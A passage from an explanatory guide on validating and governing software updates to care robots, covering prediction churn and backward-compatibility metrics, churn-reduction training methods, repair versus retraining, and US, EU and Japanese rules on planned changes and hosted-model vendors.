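The manufacturer should set the pass criteria before the release and compare the updated robots with robots still running the old version over the same weeks. Without that comparison, a spell of hot weather or a broadband fault could look like an effect of the update. If missed reminders increase, the manufacturer should stop the release, take the affected robots out of service, save their logs and restore the last configuration that passed.

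Restoring an earlier version of the software doesn't undo what the robot has already done in the home. According to the monograph, a robot that repeats a command after losing the confirmation can double a dose. Someone should therefore check the dispenser against the log before the medicine robot resumes work. Some firmware can't return to an earlier version, so the manufacturer needs a tested recovery method before installing an update.

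### How a better average can hide new failures

In an invented test with 1,000 cases, the old version fails 50 and the new version fails 40. The success rate rises from 95% to 96%, which looks like a good reason to approve the update. But 35 of the 40 failures are cases that the old version handled:

| | New version succeeds | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version succeeds | 915 | 35 |
| Old version fails | 45 | 5 |

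The update therefore repairs 45 cases and breaks 35. In *Launch and Iterate* (2016), Milani Fard and colleagues define prediction churn as the share of cases for which two versions give different outputs. If each case has only two possible outputs, churn here is (45 + 35)/1,000 = 8%. An update that improved the success rate by the same amount without breaking any cases would have a churn of 1%.

Churn counts repairs and new failures alike. The compatibility score counts only the losses. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, introduced the idea of an update's compatibility with what users have already experienced. The score is the share of the old version's successes that the new version keeps:

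Compatibility = 915/950 = 96.3%

The same table also shows that the improvement may be due to chance. Only 80 cases help show which version is better, because both versions succeed or both fail on the other 920. If the versions were equally good, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 45 to 35 about 31% of the time. If the new version had repaired ten cases and broken none, the average would have risen just as much, but chance would produce a split that uneven only about once in 500 tests.

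New failures may also affect only a few people. If the 1,000 cases came equally from 20 homes and all 35 new failures occurred in one of them, that home's success rate could drop from 100% to 30% while the average rose. *Physical AI* similarly warns that a fleet average can hide a problem with one version of a gripper. An operator should therefore ask for results by home, hardware version and function. A single new failure in handling calls for help is enough reason to stop the release until someone has explained it.

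### People who have learned the old errors

New failures can do more harm than old ones because people adapt to the faults they know. In a 2019 paper, *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal and colleagues had people play a game in which they judged whether objects from a factory were defective, with advice from an AI system. Players gradually learned when the advice was wrong. An update that made the AI more accurate overall but wrong in situations where players had learned to trust it could lower the team's score.

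A daughter may likewise learn that the medicine robot mishears her mother when the television is on, and phone on those evenings. Suppose the robot makes 20 such mistakes a year and she catches them all. If an update reduces the number to 15, but the mistakes now happen when her mother has a cold and nobody phones, her mother's care is worse even though the robot makes fewer mistakes.

The game is weak evidence of how large this effect would be in a home. A care home with high staff turnover may have few people who know the robot's faults, and someone with dementia may never learn them. For such users, a high compatibility score matters less than a low number of serious failures. The support line should still tell carers what the update has changed, including situations where the robot now does worse.

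### Training a new version to agree with the old one

Some churn comes from training itself. *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* (2018) points out that retraining a neural network can alter its predictions even if nothing else has changed. A manufacturer can measure this by training the old model again on the same data and comparing the two copies' predictions. If the copies disagree on 6% of cases and an update produces 8% churn, most of that churn may be unrelated to the intended improvement.

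An extra copy can also show which cases are likely to change. On eight chemistry datasets, *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) found that disagreement between two training runs predicted these changes better than a single model's uncertainty. A manufacturer could use such disagreements to choose which recorded evenings its staff should check by hand. *Locally Adaptive Label Smoothing for Predictive Churn* (2021) notes that checking is expensive because someone often has to label each disagreement. In the invented test, staff would have to check 80 cases rather than 1,000.

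Several methods can reduce churn. Bansal and colleagues add a training penalty for errors on cases that the old model got right. Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2021), in *Churn Reduction via Distillation*, train the new model partly to copy the old model's outputs, and prove that this is equivalent to setting a limit on churn. The 2018 study trained two copies of a model together so that each learned from the other, which reduced churn by 35% without increasing the computation needed to run the finished model. Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg (2023), in *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction*, keep both the old and new models and combine their predictions. A care robot using this method would need room for two models on its computer.

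With all these methods, a model that stays close to the old one may also keep some of its mistakes. The right balance can differ between users. A household that depends on the fall alarm might want almost no new failures, while one that mostly uses the robot for company might prefer better conversation. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adjusts the penalty to each user, and in one test the benefit varied widely between groups.

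None of this work involved robots, and the methods require access to the model's training. If a robot uses a hosted language model, its operator can measure churn by sending the model the same phrases before and after an update, but only the vendor can train the new version to agree with the old one.

### When to repair and when to retrain

When the robot's performance declines, *Physical AI* recommends finding the cause before retraining on recent data, which is tempting because an engineer can do it remotely. If a camera mount has come loose, someone should tighten it and recalibrate the camera. If the robot detects a new kind of cap correctly but keeps failing to open it, new demonstrations or a revised model may help. Retraining after every problem could teach the model to compensate for a machine that is wearing out.

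The same rule applies in a home. A new walking frame or slurred speech after a stroke is a real change in the woman's life, so the model should adapt to it. A worn mat or scratched scanner window should be replaced, just as the simulated aircraft needed a new camera when its images became noisy. If the meaning of a record field has changed, a programmer should correct the conversion, because a model retrained on misread dose times would learn the wrong times.

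Retraining can hide wear until the part is almost useless. Suppose the mat reads 58 kilograms when new and its reading falls by 0.2 kilograms a month. If the manufacturer retrains the software every month and resets the monitor to the latest average, each month's drop is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation of 2 kilograms. After three years the reading has fallen by more than 7 kilograms without a clear alarm. A monitor that used the original 58 would have detected the wear within the first year. The reference values should therefore stay fixed when the model changes, until someone has inspected the part.

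Hiding the wear also makes replacing the mat riskier, because the software may have adapted to the worn one. A new mat therefore has to go through the same approval steps as a software update.

### Frozen models, periodic updates and continual learning

A frozen model doesn't change after release. Its test results remain valid as long as conditions stay the same, and an engineer can rerun the data from a past evening and get the same plan. But the woman, her house and her medicines will change, and the model will not adapt. A hosted model can also be only partly frozen, because the vendor may retire it.

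With periodic updates, the manufacturer collects data for some months, trains a new version and tests it before release. Each update changes some of the robot's behaviour, but people know when this happens and can undo it. The robot may perform worse between updates, for instance in the weeks after its user has a stroke, so a carer should be able to adjust simple settings by hand.

A model that learns continually can adapt within days, but it is very hard to validate. A robot that gives one reminder each evening and updates itself every night never completes more than one trial with the same version. Pooling results from 299 homes doesn't help if each robot learns from its own household, because the robots then have different models. The robot's own actions also shape the data it learns from.

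The best choice depends on the function. It makes sense to freeze the rules for medicines and emergency calls between approved releases, and to update speech recognition and fall detection periodically. Continual learning suits preferences that can do little harm, such as the volume of the robot's voice, as long as the manufacturer limits how far the robot can change them. For example, a reminder that drifted five minutes later every week would stop drifting after two weeks if the robot could move it by no more than ten minutes in total.

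### Which care robots are medical devices

The legal rules on updates depend first on whether the robot is a medical device, which usually depends on the purpose the manufacturer claims for it. Under US law, medical devices include products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the body's structure or function. The EU's Medical Device Regulation includes products intended to compensate for a disability, so a robot arm that feeds someone who can't use their hands may qualify.

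Robots that carry linen, hold conversations or make video calls normally fall outside medical device law, and so do many that only remind people to eat or exercise. A manufacturer can change a robot's legal status by what it claims about the robot. For example, PARO, a robot seal that looks like a toy, is a medical device in the United States.

The medicine robot is a borderline case. If it carries sealed compartments at times a pharmacist has set, the manufacturer could argue that it only delivers things. That argument is much weaker if the robot changes the dose or decides from sensor readings that the woman needs an ambulance. A language model makes the robot harder to classify because it may give medical advice that nobody planned. An operator should ask the manufacturer to state in writing which law it has applied to which functions.

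A robot that medical device law doesn't cover still has to meet general product safety rules and, in the EU, usually machinery rules. But no medical regulator reviews its updates, so the operator depends much more on the contract and the approval procedure above.

### Planned changes under US rules

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers get approval for some updates in advance. Its final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends a plan in three parts. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their effects. If the FDA accepts the plan as part of the original application, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

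The FDA's earlier version of the guidance, from December 2024, divides the methods into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures, and requires manufacturers to link each planned change to the methods that apply to it. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that some changes will still need a new application. For example, the manufacturer of a fall detector might plan to retrain it every year on recordings from more homes, with a minimum detection rate for each release. The manufacturer could not use the same plan to let the robot start choosing doses, because that is a new purpose.

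The US rules on monitoring are less settled. In draft guidance quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*, the FDA warns that AI devices may perform worse after release and recommends that manufacturers have a plan for monitoring their performance. In 2025 the agency asked for comments on how to measure performance in real use, including how to detect changes in a device's inputs and outputs. According to Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), the FDA emphasised that this request did not set out proposed or final expectations. Frameworks for evaluating real-world performance were among the agency's priorities for 2026, but it had not published them when the law firm Hogan Lovells reviewed those priorities in *AI as health care*.

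Some manufacturers oppose new monitoring rules. *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reports their argument that existing duties to handle complaints, collect feedback and correct faulty products are enough. These duties work well when someone notices a fault and complains, but they protect less well against changes that go unnoticed. For example, a user who doesn't get a reminder may not remember that one was due.

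In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, including language models. The agency is considering a range of controls on changes, from a record in the manufacturer's own files to FDA approval before each change, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). It is also considering running products in the background before release without using their output, testing them repeatedly afterwards, and accepting more uncertainty at approval in exchange for closer monitoring. Accepting more uncertainty would suit products that are hard to test fully in advance, but it moves some of the risk to the first users. The agency also asks whether functions for patients are riskier than those for clinicians, because patients may be less able to recognise a wrong answer.

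None of this is binding yet. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says it is neither draft nor final guidance. The comment period closed on 19 October 2026, and the agency received more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Formal policy could take months or years, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The trade publication MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way, so a US manufacturer seeking approval for the medicine robot's conversations would have no close precedent.

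### Machinery and AI rules in the European Union

Most care robots that move are machinery under EU law, so the new Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, applies to them from 20 January 2027. If machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour" performs a safety function, such as stopping before the robot hits someone, an independent body must assess that function before sale. The wording clearly covers a function that keeps learning in the home. It is less clear whether it covers a model that developers trained once and then froze, so a manufacturer should ask an assessment body early.

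The regulation also covers changes after sale. Manufacturers must make it possible to keep a log of new safety software versions for five years and data on the software's safety decisions for one year. A business that makes a substantial modification, meaning one the manufacturer did not plan and that creates or increases a danger, takes on the manufacturer's legal duties. A care home that installs its own navigation software could therefore become responsible for the robot's safety.

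The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI systems, including risk management, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of these duties and changed how they apply to machinery. The main dates for care robots are now:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
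| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the European Commission's guidance and template for monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for uses that the AI Act lists separately, such as emotion recognition |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in medical devices that need independent assessment, and the deadline for equivalent rules on machinery |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

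A companion robot that infers sadness from someone's face or voice could therefore have high-risk duties before a robot that carries things.

The AI Act's high-risk duties no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules, covering risk management, monitoring and incident reports. Until specific standards exist, manufacturers can use the standards written for the AI Act. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that harmonised machinery standards for AI are not yet available, but that the essential health and safety requirements still apply. Manufacturers therefore can't wait until 2028 to make a learned safety function safe.

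The Omnibus also narrows the definition of a "safety component", which helps determine whether an AI system is high-risk. Systems used only for convenience or user assistance no longer count unless their failure would endanger health or safety. In the medicine robot, the obstacle detector is clearly a safety component and the small-talk function is not. The function that interprets "I'll take it later" is harder to classify, because the manufacturer may describe it as user assistance, but a mistake could lead to a missed or repeated dose.

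Updates can also bring an older robot under the AI Act. High-risk systems on the market before the duties start are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. This exemption does not cover systems intended for public authorities. It spares manufacturers from redoing the paperwork for every old robot, but it also gives them a reason to avoid improvements. An operator who buys in 2027 should ask whether the manufacturer intends to keep updating that model after August 2028.

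The AI Act also allows advance approval. If the manufacturer of a high-risk system that keeps learning describes future changes in its first assessment, those changes don't count as substantial modifications. The Medical Device Regulation also requires manufacturers of medical devices to collect data on the device throughout its life, report serious incidents and get approval from their independent assessor for changes that could affect safety.

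### Japan and international guidance

Japan, where care homes have used robots for many years, has had a scheme similar to the US plans, called IDATEN, since 2020. Medical device manufacturers can have a plan for future changes confirmed and then make those changes after notifying the authorities. However, many Japanese care robots, such as lifting aids and bed sensors, are welfare equipment and not medical devices, so the scheme doesn't apply to them. Japan's 2025 AI law mainly promotes the technology and sets no penalties.

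An international group of medical device regulators published guidance on such plans in 2026. Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* says that the guidance is meant to harmonise national rules for software but does not cover other kinds of change. A new mattress mat with different electronics would therefore need separate treatment, even if it affected the reminder more than any software update.

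### Who must act when a vendor changes a hosted model

When a vendor changes the language model behind a care robot, the robot's manufacturer has to find out whether the robot still works. According to Covington's summary of the 2026 discussion paper, manufacturers of US medical devices must evaluate the finished device, not just the model inside it. The FDA has asked how manufacturers should detect such changes, and suggests contracts and technical controls. It also proposes letting model developers voluntarily file confidential information about their models for device manufacturers to cite. This would help with a first approval, but it would protect the robot's user from a later change only if the vendor kept the file up to date.

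EU law gives the manufacturer more leverage when a system is high-risk under the AI Act. Under the Omnibus, the manufacturer and the model's supplier must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the manufacturer needs to meet its duties. Member states must set penalties for breaking this rule. The law doesn't specify a notice period for updates, so the manufacturer must negotiate one. Manufacturers have no right to such an agreement for robots outside the high-risk category, including most robots that only provide company.

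For the medicine robot, a useful contract would guarantee a dated version of the model, 90 days' notice before its retirement, and access to both the old and new versions during that time. Ninety days is enough for a month of silent running, a month on ten robots and a month to extend the release or find another supplier. If the vendor refuses, the manufacturer can run a model on the robot itself or keep the medicine commands out of the hosted model, for instance with buttons for "taken", "later" and "help".

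If a vendor changes a model without notice, the manufacturer may first detect the change when it runs its weekly test phrases. It should then switch the affected functions to their fallback, tell operators the same day, and test the new model before restoring those functions. Operators can act without waiting for proof that the vendor is at fault. For example, a care home can tell staff to give the evening reminders themselves, and the daughter can give hers by phone at eight.

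The family may also have a claim if the change causes harm. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products sold after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect introduced by an update while the product remains under its control, or for failing to supply an update needed for safety. To make a claim, the family has to show what changed and when, so the contract should also entitle them to the robot's version history.
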